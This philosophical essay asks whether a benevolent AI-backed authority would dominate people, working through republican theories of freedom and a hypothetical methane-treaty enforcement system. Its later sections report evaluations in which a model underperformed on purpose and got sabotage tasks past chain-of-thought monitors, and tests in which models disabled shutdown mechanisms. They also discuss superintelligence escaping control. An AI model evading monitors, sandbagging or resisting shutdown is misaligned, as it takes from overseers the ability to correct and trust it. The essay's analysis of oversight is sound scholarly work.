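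How badly a power affects someone also depends on how likely it is to be used against them. After the attacks of September 2001, the Patriot Act gave the United States government new powers over everyone in the country. Carter and Shnayderman compare Joe, a white Christian insurance worker in rural South Dakota, with Musa, a devout Muslim student from Pakistan who studies nuclear physics. On List and Valentini's view, the law affects both men's freedom equally, while Carter and Shnayderman think it reduces Musa's much more. A republican should agree that Musa has lost more. Officials may have the same legal power over both men, but only Musa has much reason to think about it when he books a flight. *Freedom, interference and domination* proposes that interference and domination each make people less free and that neither reduces to the other. This view fits the two cases better than a theory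 that counts only interference or only domination.

### Can the people dominate a person?

Pettit's refusal to count good intentions as protection creates another difficulty, because good intentions are all that keep most groups of neighbours from attacking any one of us. Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that this makes republican freedom self-contradictory.

Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom can overpower him together, though none can alone. If one master wants to overpower him and the other two are kind, the slave is clearly at the mercy of the kind ones, since either could change his mind and join in. Simpson argues that the slave is still unfree if all three are kind, because he still has reason to flatter them and only their goodwill protects him. His real-world example is a young Dalit, a member of the castes that others in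 India once treated as untouchable, who draws water from a well that higher castes also use. The Dalit is plainly dominated if an angry Brahmin is looking for someone to help attack him. If all the villagers have come to reject caste, he can draw water without worry, but only their beliefs have changed.

Pettit could answer that no single villager or master can overpower anyone. But then the people have no power over the government either, because no citizen can overthrow it alone. Simpson borrows Pettit's example of holidaymakers who link arms to pull a drowning swimmer out of the sea. None of them could rescue him alone, but even before they link arms, it would be wrong to say that they cannot save him together. Everyone lives under domination whether or not this kind of shared power is real. If it is, citizens can restrain their government, but any group of them can also overpower any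 one person. If it is not, nobody restrains the government.

This objection goes further than Dowding's about coalitions, because Pettit cannot dismiss the coalitions without losing popular control as well. Giving each person an equal say in what the group does does not help either, since a gang may attack one of its own members. Simpson concludes that freedom must be compatible with living among people restrained only by their own decency. Republics therefore depend on civic virtue, as Machiavelli thought, and institutions alone cannot make people free.

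Lovett and Pettit reply that people who might act together are not always able to. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park near her home every evening. If 1,000 people live beside the park, there are 499,500 pairs who could attack her together, and on Simpson's account every pair dominates her. But even two neighbours who would both like to attack her cannot do so together unless each knows what the other wants and both can see how to do it. In a healthy society, asking around for a partner is risky, because most people will be horrified. Lovett and Pettit call a group that already has this shared knowledge a capable team, and only a capable team can dominate.

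White customers in a café in the early twentieth-century American South could act as a team, like the diners a homeless man faces in Lovett's restaurant example, because each knew the others would back up anyone who told a black customer to leave. Citizens of a working democracy can likewise act as a team against a government that breaks the constitution, since protesters can expect support and civic groups are ready to organise it. The same civic norms and groups make it hard to mobilise people against a random individual.

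This reply defeats the claim that republican freedom is impossible, because citizens who are well placed to stop a coup can still be badly placed to persecute the jogger. But Lovett and Pettit speak of random individuals, and persecution rarely picks its victims at random. Where eighty people out of a hundred share a language and always vote together, they already know whom they can count on against the other twenty. The people at large may then be able to act together both to stop a coup and to persecute the minority.

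Lovett and Pettit's treatment of the three masters is also awkward. They deny that the masters dominate the slave if they have never discussed interfering, but they admit that he may have good reason to fear them because they could so easily agree to interfere. They attribute this fear to the probability that the masters will form a team. Carter and Kramer could reply that if a probability can give the slave reason to be afraid here, it can do the same elsewhere.

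Simpson's point about virtue also holds in a weaker form. A would-be attacker in the park faces an outside check, because his neighbours would refuse to help him and might call the police. But that check exists only because most of them are decent, and no institution can guarantee that they will stay so. *Freedom and Trust* (2019) is Simpson's rejoinder to Lovett and Pettit.

Lovett and Pettit leave aside whether international institutions could control states, and their reply works less well at that level. Unlike strangers in a park, governments meet in the same buildings, know one another's views and have staff who plan joint action, so those able to rein in an agency can usually also turn on a fellow member. A council of fifteen could make this harder by letting any five members suspend an agency's order while requiring twelve votes to penalize a member. Five governments could then stop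 an abusive agency without gaining the power to punish anyone, though twelve acting together could still abuse their power.

### Unfree or inferior

The American philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have noticed a real wrong but described it badly. As Simpson reports his view, the trouble with a kind master is that his slave is his inferior, whether or not the slave has lost any freedom. If Daniel knows that his master will never interfere, he has no need to flatter him, but he is still someone's slave.

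Kolodny also doubts that popular control could give citizens the freedom Pettit promises. In a country of 50 million voters, each has one fifty-millionth of the control, an equal share but too small to put any of them in control of the state. But equal shares do mean that no voter ranks above another, so Kolodny's account explains why political equality is worth having even though it gives hardly anyone the power to change a result.

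Kolodny's account gives more plausible answers to several of the hard cases. Mark could stab his wife as easily as she could stab him, so neither is above the other. The joggers and their neighbours are equally exposed to one another. Gaus's general has a terrible weapon, but nobody defers to him. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could crush everyone nearby but spends his days foraging and meditating alone. Kramer thinks the giant dominates his neighbours without making them less free. On Kolodny's view, it is hard to see the giant as anyone's superior, since he takes no part in their society.

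But a standard based on inferiority may be easier for a powerful person to meet. According to Lovett and Pettit, Kolodny thinks it is enough to prevent subordination if the powerful are "resolutely disposed to refrain" from using their power. They reply that this disposition does not prevent domination. By Kolodny's standard, Daniel's master would probably still subordinate him, because law and custom rank Daniel below his master even when the master asks for nothing. A powerful official might not subordinate anyone if nobody treats the official as a better sort of person and the official is firmly committed to leaving others alone.

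Kolodny's view could also lead to a different judgment about rule by something that is not a person. Suppose the villages along a river replace their water commissioners with an automatic sluice, which follows a formula that nobody can change. A farmer whose field gets less water has lost something, but she is not below anyone, as she would be if the engineers could secretly reset the formula. Pettit might also find no domination here, because the sluice has no will. Hamilton (2025) reports in *Digital Domination* that Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram make a similar argument that algorithms cannot dominate, though they warn that an algorithm may pass on the will of its makers.

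Pettit and Kolodny would disagree more sharply about a ruler that has purposes of its own but is not a person. Pettit holds that companies and states can dominate, so his objection is not limited to human rulers. For Kolodny, it depends on whether people can be inferior to such a ruler in the way they can be inferior to one another. If only a person can be someone's superior, obeying the ruler might leave everyone equal, as long as it did not favour some people over others. That would be an advantage over human rule, but the farmers could still object that they cannot change the formula. On Young's 1990 definition, which needs no dominating agent, their inability to change it would be domination.

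### What is left of the premise

Republicans can hold that people are less free when somebody already has a power over their important choices, can use it more or less at will, and faces no outside check that would stop him. On this premise, a ruler who never abuses such a power still dominates. Republicans do not need the stronger claim that any possibility of interference takes away freedom, which fails because it makes Mark as unfree as Daniel.

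If Carter and Kramer are right, a ruler who is very unlikely to misuse power leaves people almost as free as if the power did not exist. But a good record is weak evidence that misuse is unlikely. After 1,000 decisions without an abuse, we can be about 95 per cent confident that the chance of abuse in similar decisions is below 0.3 per cent. If nobody resisted those decisions, however, the record does not show how the ruler would treat people who did, and Carter and Kramer count what people might attempt as well as what they do. A small yearly risk also adds up. A 0.1 per cent chance each year that the ruler turns abusive comes to nearly 10 per cent over a century, and if nobody can remove the ruler, the abuse could continue indefinitely.

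The probability view also gives people strong reasons to want a ruler they can challenge and replace. These reasons weaken as evidence of the ruler's reliability improves, but the republican reason does not. On Kolodny's view, a human ruler needs more than a good record, because people must also be able to regard the ruler as an equal who holds an office. A ruler that is not a person might satisfy this view without elections or complaints, so long as no group of people ruled through it.

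## Whether a benevolent AI-backed authority would dominate

An AI-backed authority is one whose decisions or enforcement rest on AI systems far more capable than the people subject to it. Whether it dominates them depends on who holds the power. Suppose forty countries sign a treaty limiting each country's methane emissions, and an AI system helps to apply it. Officials could use the system to enforce their own decisions. The treaty's governing body could leave the decisions to the system but keep the right to overrule it. Or the system could keep ruling after everyone had lost the power to remove it. The last case is hypothetical, since no such system exists and experts disagree about whether anyone could build one.

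### Who would hold the power

If officials use AI to enforce their own decisions, it is the officials who may dominate. Countries that cannot control these officials are under their power whether the officials use human inspectors or satellites and automatic fines. But AI could make the officials harder to check. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, who may refuse an order, and Pettit and Gädeke both count on the powerful needing others to at least tolerate what they do. A ruler whose machines did most of this work would depend on far fewer people.

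*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds human performance in nearly every field, could make totalitarian rule last. The concern extends beyond governments. Hamilton argues that algorithms already give company executives and foreign parties power that state institutions fail to hold to account.

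If the governing body lets the system decide, the body may still dominate the countries, because it can overrule the system. Having a system work out their limits does not in itself make the countries less free, provided that they control the body and the body controls the system. In practice, the body may find the system hard to control. Suppose the system makes 10,000 decisions a year, and five commissioners can each review one a day on 200 working days. They will read 1,000, and the other nine in ten will take effect unread. If the commissioners use the countries' complaints to choose which decisions to read, they still have what Pettit calls virtual control over the rest. If they read at random, or approve whatever they read, the countries have no effective way to complain.

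*Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an overview of a handbook, summarises a chapter by Bertsou and colleagues comparing rule by human experts with rule by AI. Both promise efficient, evidence-based decisions, but AI can make decisions harder to understand, question and hold accountable. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) adds that people authorise their leaders on the condition that they are rough equals, and that this condition would lapse if people came to regard an adviser as superintelligent, because nobody would feel qualified to disagree. Commissioners with such an adviser might never overrule it again. On the republican view, they would still be responsible for its decisions because they would still have the power to overrule it. Whoever could secretly change the system's instructions, such as the company that built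 it, would also have power over the countries.

### A friendly master

The worry about a system that nobody can remove goes back at least to 1970, when Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that people might never regain control from computers, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Many people who share this worry work on what they call the Friendly AI problem, which is how to ensure that a superintelligence would stay sympathetic to human beings. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that solving this problem would not make us free.

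Sparrow's argument applies Pettit's 1997 definition of domination. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices, and nothing would force it to follow their interests as they understand them. Its power would therefore be arbitrary, and people would be unfree even if it never harmed them, just as a pet is still a pet when its owner gives it the run of the house. Sparrow assumes that such a system might exist but does not predict that it will. He notes that many computer scientists think the discussion is silly, and admits that he struggles to form an opinion himself.

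One reply is that a friendly system would interfere only in our interests. Sparrow answers that a dictator who did this would still be a dictator, and that power used in our interests is compatible with freedom only if we could resist it. He also considers a better version of the reply, citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In this version, the system would ask people what they wanted and then bring it about efficiently, acting as an executive rather than a legislature.

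He accepts that AI can be a useful tool in this way, but objects that for republicans power must be "hostage to reason". He takes this to require that rulers justify what they do in terms that citizens accept, and that citizens who remain unconvinced be able to stop them, if necessary by overthrowing them. A friendly superintelligence might give excellent justifications. But those who worry about superintelligence assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power, so it would stop only if it chose to.

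Another reply is that designers could fix the system's goals so that it never turned against us. Sparrow thinks a system that merely never wanted to harm people would still dominate them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. He concedes that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. A system incapable of wanting to act against our interests would leave us free, but he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and finds it unclear whether something so limited would be an agent. Fixing the goals could also make matters worse, because the machine might forever follow an idea of our interests that we no longer shared.

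His concession about a system that cannot want to harm us is right on Pettit's 1997 account but not on his later one. If a system's design forces it to follow the interests that people avow, including new ones, its power is not arbitrary in the 1997 sense. But people would still not control it, and Pettit has required such control since 2012. And if the system were not an agent, its designers would have imposed their will on everyone who lived after them, as they would by writing a constitution that nobody could amend.

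Sparrow also applies Pettit's eyeball test and thinks people would pander to a superintelligence as dogs and cats do to their owners. But if the system were kind whatever they did, they would not need to flatter it, just as Daniel would not need to flatter such a master.

He concludes that a concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but the benefits would have to be spectacular, and he thinks people should regard the prospect as a threat rather than a promise.

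### The comparison with God

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies that by the same reasoning we should not want a benevolent God to exist. He borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's idea of God as an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free agent, who must therefore be perfectly good. People could not control such a God, overthrow him or meet him as an equal, so he would dominate them for the same reasons that a friendly superintelligence would.

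The comparison with God also weakens the doubt about whether a system with fixed goals could be an agent. A perfectly good God could not want to do evil, yet few people deny that such a God would be an agent. Luck adds that an ordinary person may be unable to want to torture a child for fun. Anyone who would like there to be a benevolent God must therefore reject some part of the argument against friendly AI. Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be free, at least if that means wanting as much freedom as possible.

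Luck supports this with two imagined futures. In both, AI gives humanity endless luxury, and people become corrupt and fearful and decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten them. In one, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests when that is right, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is better, although humanity is less free in it. He calls the aim "optimal freedom", the most freedom people can have while leaving a well-disposed ruler able to interfere for the right reasons. He compares this to parenting, citing the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that removing all of parents' arbitrary power over their children would deprive the children of care and intimacy that matter more.

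Neither example supports a ruler that nobody can challenge. Republicans already think a people's liberties should not include attacking other peoples, so they can welcome whatever stops the attack. But they would object if the AI could later turn on humanity or the aliens and neither could do anything about it. Parents have power over their children for a limited time, and courts can take the children away. Luck himself says children's vulnerability may justify a kind of domination that is not justified over adults.

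The comparison with God does show that we cannot conclude we should not want something just because it would dominate us. But some people would accept that we should not want God to exist. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, for example, has written that he hopes there is no God. The cases also differ in an important way, because Swinburne's God is good by definition, while people would have to find out whether an AI was good, and some of them would have to decide to build it on behalf of everyone else. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler. He claims only that, if it were, the loss of freedom would not make its existence bad.

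Luck finds some support in Pettit's own work. In 1997, after listing what a republican state should do to prevent domination, Pettit worried that only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" might be able to sustain such a republic. Luck suggests that Pettit's intuition may therefore favour superintelligent rulers, although he allows that the remark may be rhetorical. But the remark concerns the kind of creature that could keep a republic's rules and checks working. A republic would welcome machine-like officials who never took bribes, but they would still have to answer to its citizens, so the remark gives little support to a ruler without checks.

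### A treaty body that makes no mistakes

It is easier to see which checks matter when the ruler is less powerful than God. Suppose the system that applies the methane treaty measures emissions correctly and applies the published limits, and nobody can tamper with it. If a country exceeds its limit, the system takes $10 million for each excess unit from money the country deposited when it joined. All forty members are states that their citizens control, and each has one vote.

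At first the members have four rights. A country can appeal to a panel of judges, who may cancel its fine. Any 27 members can override the system by setting aside a decision or changing a limit. Every five years the members can replace the system with another one or with human inspectors. Any country can leave the treaty on a year's notice. The table shows whether the system's power is arbitrary under each account as the members lose these rights one after another.

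| What the members have lost | Lovett: effective public rules | Pettit 1997: forced to track avowed interests | Pettit 2012: equally shared control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not arbitrary | Not arbitrary | Controlled |
| Appeal | Not arbitrary | Arbitrary towards members who are always outvoted | Not controlled by members who are always outvoted |
| Appeal and override | Not arbitrary | Largely arbitrary between reviews | Weakly controlled, through the reviews |
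| Appeal, override and replacement | Perhaps not arbitrary | Arbitrary | Uncontrolled, except by members who can afford to leave |
| All four | Perhaps not arbitrary | Arbitrary | Uncontrolled |

Suppose the members lose the right of appeal, and lightning sets fire to a peat bog in a country with a limit of 100 units. The country emits 108 and pays $80 million. The system has made no mistake, but a panel might have agreed that the treaty was never meant to punish countries for lightning. Without an appeal, the country must persuade 26 other members to set the fine aside. On Lovett's account, losing the right of appeal makes no difference, because the system still applies known rules reliably. On both of Pettit's accounts, it matters a great deal to a country that the others always outvote. Those members dominate the country because they still control the system.

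Without the right to override, no majority can change the limits between reviews. Suppose a cheap method of capturing methane from coal mines appears, while rice farmers find no way to cut their emissions. Limits that were once fair now burden the rice-growing countries most, and those countries may have to wait five years for relief. On Lovett's account, this arrangement is even less objectionable than before, since the members' votes were the main way the limits could change unpredictably. On Pettit's accounts, the members are like voters who can dismiss their government every five years but cannot influence it in between.

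Once the members can no longer replace the system, it rules every country that cannot realistically leave. Countries that can leave have less leverage over it than they would over a human organisation, which loses money and standing when members go and may change its rules to keep them. This system would apply the same limits to whoever remained. Once no member can leave either, none has any recourse against the system, and on Pettit's view it then dominates them all in methane policy, though not in school policy. Carter and Kramer, who judge freedom by how probable interference is, might see little wrong with this if the limits suited everyone.

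Whether the system dominates on Lovett's account depends on what makes the rules effective. As long as the members can replace the system, they can make it keep to the rules. Once they cannot, the rules hold only because of how the system works. If it cannot depart from them, they constrain it, and it does not dominate on Lovett's account, though it does on Pettit's. If it could depart from them but never does, they restrain it no more than a kind master's habits restrain him, and it dominates on both accounts. People who had watched the system apply the rules correctly for fifty years might be unable to tell whether it could depart from them.

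Unlike slaves, the members can plan ahead and need not flatter anyone, but they cannot change a limit that has become unfair. His account leaves out this important problem even where it clears the system of domination. It also matters which rights the members lose. If they had lost only the right to exit and kept the other three, they would be much like citizens of a democracy, whose towns generally cannot secede. On Pettit's later account, exit is therefore the least valuable of the four rights as long as the others work.

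### Checks that fail together

The members might lose control without formally losing any of these rights. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers a "bounded superintelligent authority", which would do a limited job such as checking that states comply with a treaty. National and local governments would keep all their other powers. Human institutions could suspend, replace or dissolve the authority, and its mandate would lapse unless they renewed it. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job.

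Rost applies six tests, trying each on an existing institution before turning to the superintelligent authority.

| Test | Existing institution | What he finds there | Verdict on a superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Risk scores in criminal sentencing | A secret formula could inform judges but not decide for them | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Central banks | Legislators can check results and replace governors | Failure that technical progress might remove |
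| Corrigibility (openness to correction and shutdown) | Roman dictators | A six-month limit worked while society could enforce it | Failure that technical progress might remove |
| Non-domination | European Commission | States, Parliament and courts can contest its acts, but some domination remains | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | The EU's yellow card | Parliaments can object, but the Commission may go ahead | Structural failure that better design might fix |
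| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Reforms added safeguards but left regulators weak | Structural failure that better design might fix |

His explanation is that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have a roughly equal understanding, which he calls cognitive comparability. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint a new one, so one check can work when another fails. If a system far exceeded its overseers in every relevant way, they could not follow its reasons, judge its performance or contest its decisions, because they would need to be able to evaluate it independently to do any of these. Even Raz's test of a good record would be hard to apply, since the system could foresee and shape the figures people used to judge it.

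Rost thinks better institutions might fix two of the four structural failures. One is that the authority's job could grow. If the methane system worked perfectly for ten years, members might ask it to set farm subsidies as well, because cattle emit methane. A crisis could also push it beyond its mandate, or the mandate's limits might be unclear. The other is that a failure in a single system at the top would affect everyone beneath it.

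He thinks the other two need new theory. Citizens could not assess justifications that no human mind could follow. He contrasts this with the sentencing formula in Wisconsin, which its developer kept as a trade secret. Disclosing the formula would have solved that problem, but disclosure would not help with reasoning beyond human understanding. Republicans normally respond to domination by reforming institutions, and he argues that this remedy does not apply when the domination comes from the gap in ability itself.

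The need for new theory is less clear for domination. People often dismiss experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, as when a patient changes surgeons. The methane system would dominate the countries if it could prevent its dismissal or persuade every overseer not to dismiss it, and existing republican theory already condemns that, as Sparrow's argument shows. If people could reliably dismiss the system, they would have some control over it without understanding it. Much therefore depends on whether a system that reasons better than its overseers could also resist them, which is a question of fact.

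Rost anticipates the objection that his argument is circular. He takes his tests from democratic and republican theory and applies them to something he defines as beyond human understanding, so failure may have been certain from the start. He answers that the tests give varied results for existing institutions, which rigged tests would not. He also says that each failure should lead us to ask whether the proposed authority or the theory is at fault. The first answer shows that the tests are not biased against institutions in general, but not that a superintelligent authority could ever have passed them. The second is better, although in giving it he concedes that the result depends partly on the standard he chose.

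Rost notes that he assumes a single system, and that several systems with different goals, each checking the others, might change the verdicts on resilience and non-domination. They would remove the single point of failure. But people who could not influence any of the systems would be safer but still without control, like subjects whom rival kings protect from one another. Rost also declares that he directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI. Readers can check his reasoning, but his position gives him an interest in finding that the field needs new theory, so that claim deserves the closest look.

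### What a people does for itself

Someone who thinks freedom is worth giving up for a perfect ruler may still have another reason to refuse. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) divides objections to rule by those who know best into two kinds. Some concern bad results, such as greater inequality, while others, including domination, concern wrongs that would remain even if the results were good. Donahue's *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (2025) also looks for an objection that would hold even if the results were good, but one not based on domination. It argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy, or rule by whoever is more likely to make correct decisions, do not apply to an AI that is more likely to be right than any humans, individually or together.

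His own objection is that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as distinct from its individual members, enough opportunity to build a record of moral achievement. For example, Parliament abolished Britain's slave trade in 1807 after decades of petitions, pamphlets and boycotts of slave-grown sugar, and the country can regard the ban as something its people did together. If a wise AI had forbidden the trade instead, individual Britons could still have been kind or brave, but the country would have earned no credit for the ban.

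The example also shows what harm the objection may allow. An AI that had forbidden the trade in 1750 would have spared more than a million Africans whom British ships carried off before 1807. It is hard to believe that they should have waited so that the British could achieve something. The objection is more plausible against a ruler that permanently takes over every important decision, because no later generation could then achieve anything together through politics. It has little force against the methane system, even after the members have lost all four rights. Forty peoples would have achieved something by agreeing to limit the harm they do, and they would still conduct the rest of their politics.

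## What would keep an AI-backed authority open to challenge

The members of the methane treaty could keep all their formal rights and still lose control of the system that applies it. A right to appeal does little for a country that cannot find out why the system fined it. Countries that no longer know how to measure methane would also gain little from a right to replace the system. To challenge such an authority, people must learn of its decisions and the reasons for them, and someone independent must be able to judge those reasons and reverse the decisions. People must also be able to replace the system and keep the means to manage without it.

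### What happens when one condition is missing

Suppose the treaty meets every condition except that the system gives no reasons. The system fines a country $80 million and sends only the total, having mistakenly counted a fire across the border as the country's own. An impartial panel would cancel the fine, but the country does not know what to tell the panel.

Suppose the system explains every fine, but the only experts on the panel who can follow the explanations work for the company that built it. Even if those experts are honest and right, the fined country has only the company's word that the explanations are sound.

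If the panel is independent but can only advise, it may publicly find the fine mistaken while the system keeps the money. Some complainants to the World Bank's Inspection Panel have ended up in much the same position.

If the panel can cancel fines but the members cannot replace the system, the same mistake will recur whenever a bog burns near that border, and the country might have to keep appealing no matter how often it wins.

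Finally, suppose the members can vote to replace the system, but over twenty years they have closed their laboratories and let their inspectors retire. Training new inspectors would take five years, and nobody could enforce the limits in the meantime. The members therefore keep a system they would like to replace, much as a poor country stays in a trade body it cannot afford to leave.

The first two conditions require people to understand the system well enough to judge its decisions, while the other three mainly require them to have power over it. As Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a regulator can order a system shut down without understanding how it works inside.

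### How existing arrangements rate

That paper applies Rost's six tests to existing arrangements for governing AI and to the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which people often propose as a model. It lists these arrangements roughly in order of how far the AI surpasses its overseers.

| Arrangement | Non-domination | Corrigibility | Accountability | Legitimacy | Resilience | Subsidiarity |
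|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Adequate |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| IAEA, as a model | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strong |
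| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Failing | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Adequate |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Strained | Failing | Failing | Failing | Strained |

Only the FDA adequately meets the standard of non-domination. It has authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, and it can order recalls. Doctors need not follow a device's advice, and patients can ask for a second opinion, although few could judge whether a device works. The British institute tests new models but cannot demand access to them or block their release. The companies revise their own commitments without consulting the people affected.

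The companies are rated higher than the institute on corrigibility because they can correct their own systems. This rating looks wrong by the republican standard, since a company that corrects itself gives nobody else any control over it. Rost concedes that another rater could call this a failure too.

He made all the ratings alone and offers his findings as hypotheses. The most capable systems in his sample also have the weakest institutions, so he cannot tell which explains the poor ratings. The trend nearly disappears when the voluntary commitments are excluded. The FDA's record is the most useful part of the comparison for republicans, because it shows that legal power and users' ability to refuse protect people even when most of them do not understand the technology.

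### Reasons that people can check

EU law already entitles some people to reasons for automated decisions. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much to reveal.

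This remedy assumes that somebody can state how the system reached its decision, which is becoming harder for the most capable models. These models work through a problem in a written "chain of thought" before answering, and their developers read it for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the company's model GPT-6 Astra, acknowledges that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got sabotage tasks past them.

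OpenAI says these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. But OpenAI also says that it takes the trend seriously and that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending its design until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all.

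Astra seems to behave better than Sol but to be harder to check. On the republican view, better behaviour does not make up for weaker supervision, though someone who cares only about the probability of harm might accept that trade-off. Astra does not govern anyone, and OpenAI can withdraw it, so the finding is a warning about using a similar model in public office.

An AI system's unreadable reasoning matters less when people can check its decisions by other means. The treaty's panel can send someone to look at the bog, just as an appeal court can examine the evidence without access to the trial judge's thoughts. Unreadable reasoning matters much more if the system decides how many lost jobs a lower emissions limit is worth, because no inspector can measure that. Rost suggests confining a superintelligent authority to areas where people can assess its results. Under that rule, the system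 could measure emissions, but the members would have to set the limits themselves.

### Remedies in law

The EU's AI Act has given people a right to complain since 2 August 2026. Anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act can complain to a national supervisory authority, or to the European Data Protection Supervisor if the complaint concerns an EU institution. The authority has to take complaints into account, but the Act does not promise the complainant a remedy.

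The other right, to an explanation, belongs to people seriously affected by a decision based on a "high-risk" system, for example in hiring, credit or border control. It formally began to apply on the same day, but a law of July 2026 postponed the main duties for such systems until 2 December 2027, and it is doubtful how much the right helps people before then. Rost also reports that by early 2025 only three of the 27 member states had named both of the national authorities that the Act requires. An explanation also does not change the decision. For that, people need other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, which let them contest some fully automated decisions and ask for a human to intervene.

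The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. States that ratify it must give people enough information to contest decisions that AI made or substantially informed, and an effective way to complain to the authorities. But the convention exempts national security, leaves states some choice over how to regulate private companies, and creates no international body to hear complaints from individuals.

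Both laws rely mainly on national authorities, so they would help people against a ministry more than against a treaty body, which usually has some immunity from national courts. The methane treaty would need its own tribunal, open to people harmed by the treaty's fines as well as to governments.

Hamilton reports Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's view that automated rule can reduce domination partly because it removes officials' discretion and moods. An appeal to human judges would bring these back. But Sparks and Jayaram's argument also requires that a bank using an algorithm to grant loans be under citizens' equal influence itself, so that customers can challenge the result. A panel that has to publish its reasons, and hears only disputed cases, involves much less discretion than rule by officials.

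### Correction by permission

The fourth condition, that people can replace the system, depends on its corrigibility, meaning that it accepts correction or shutdown. Rost calls this the most important requirement, and also the most paradoxical, because a corrigible superintelligence would accept limits it could overcome. It might accept them because it valued doing so, but ensuring that it had this value is the problem its designers have to solve. Its design might make the limits inescapable, but nobody has shown how to do this for so capable a system. It might not be capable enough to escape them, but then it would not be the kind of system he is considering. He leaves open whether a system could also decide for itself that accepting correction was the best way to keep people's trust.

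Republicans have to ask whether people control an authority that they can correct only because it lets them. If the methane system would obey an order to shut down but could refuse, it resembles a master who has promised to free his slave on request and intends to do so. The promise is valuable, but the master still decides whether to keep it.

This reasoning may be too broad. Most armies could overthrow their parliaments and don't because their officers choose not to, yet few people would say that the Danish army dominates the Danes. The difference is that a colonel who stops obeying still needs other people to go along with him, whereas a single system that ran the satellites, the accounts and the fines might not need anyone.

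It therefore helps to ask what people could do if the system stopped accepting correction. The treaty's members could keep their deposits in banks that release money only with the members' consent, make the system's mandate expire unless they renew it, and house its computers in several countries, each able to cut off the computers it hosts. If these measures would work against a system that resisted, the members control it, and its compliance only makes correction quicker; otherwise, they depend on its goodwill.

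Current AI systems are not always willing to be shut down. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reported in 2025 that several leading models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even when instructed not to. The tests were artificial and later models may do better, but the results are a reason not to rely on a system's willingness alone.

Corrigibility also leaves open whose corrections the system accepts. If it shut down only when its builder told it to, the builder would have power over all forty countries, and that power would grow as the system obeyed more reliably.

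### Managing without the system

People can lose the ability to do without a system quite quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI to spot growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

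Political scientist Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, argues that the ability to leave distinguishes a citizen from a subject, and that people cannot take the history they build up with one company's AI to a rival. This overstates the value of exit, which protects people least when leaving is hardest. Her proposal does more than offer exit, though. A county historical society would run a small AI system, trained on local records, under a three-year charter. The system would be retired unless the society's board voted to renew it, and the deeds and newspapers would remain.

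The treaty's members could do something similar by keeping inspectors who recheck a sample of the readings. If the system saves them $100 million a year and the inspectors cost $10 million, they give up a tenth of the savings to keep a real power to dismiss the system. The inspectors would also give the panel evidence that did not come from the system.

### Systems that check one another

Another proposal is to have several AI systems monitor each other. Rost thinks any workable superintelligent authority would need this. The protection depends on the systems failing in different ways. Suppose two systems each miss 10 of every 100 wrongful fines. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss about one wrongful fine in 100. If the same flawed satellite data causes half of each system's misses, both will miss more than five in 100.

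If the two systems settled their disagreements between themselves, the members would be safer but would still control neither system. If both systems had to agree before a limit could change, either could keep an unfair limit in place, and the members could do nothing about it.

It would be different if one of the systems worked for the challenger. A fined country could hire a system to examine the decision and find, for example, that the fire began across the border. The human judges would then only have to establish where the fire began, which is much easier than following the whole calculation. Opposing lawyers help judges in a similar way. Poor countries would need money for such help, as poor defendants need legal aid, and the judges might still side with whichever system produced the more persuasive argument. But the countries could choose and dismiss their own system, and people would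 decide the dispute, whereas without these features the proposal only divides the power over those countries.

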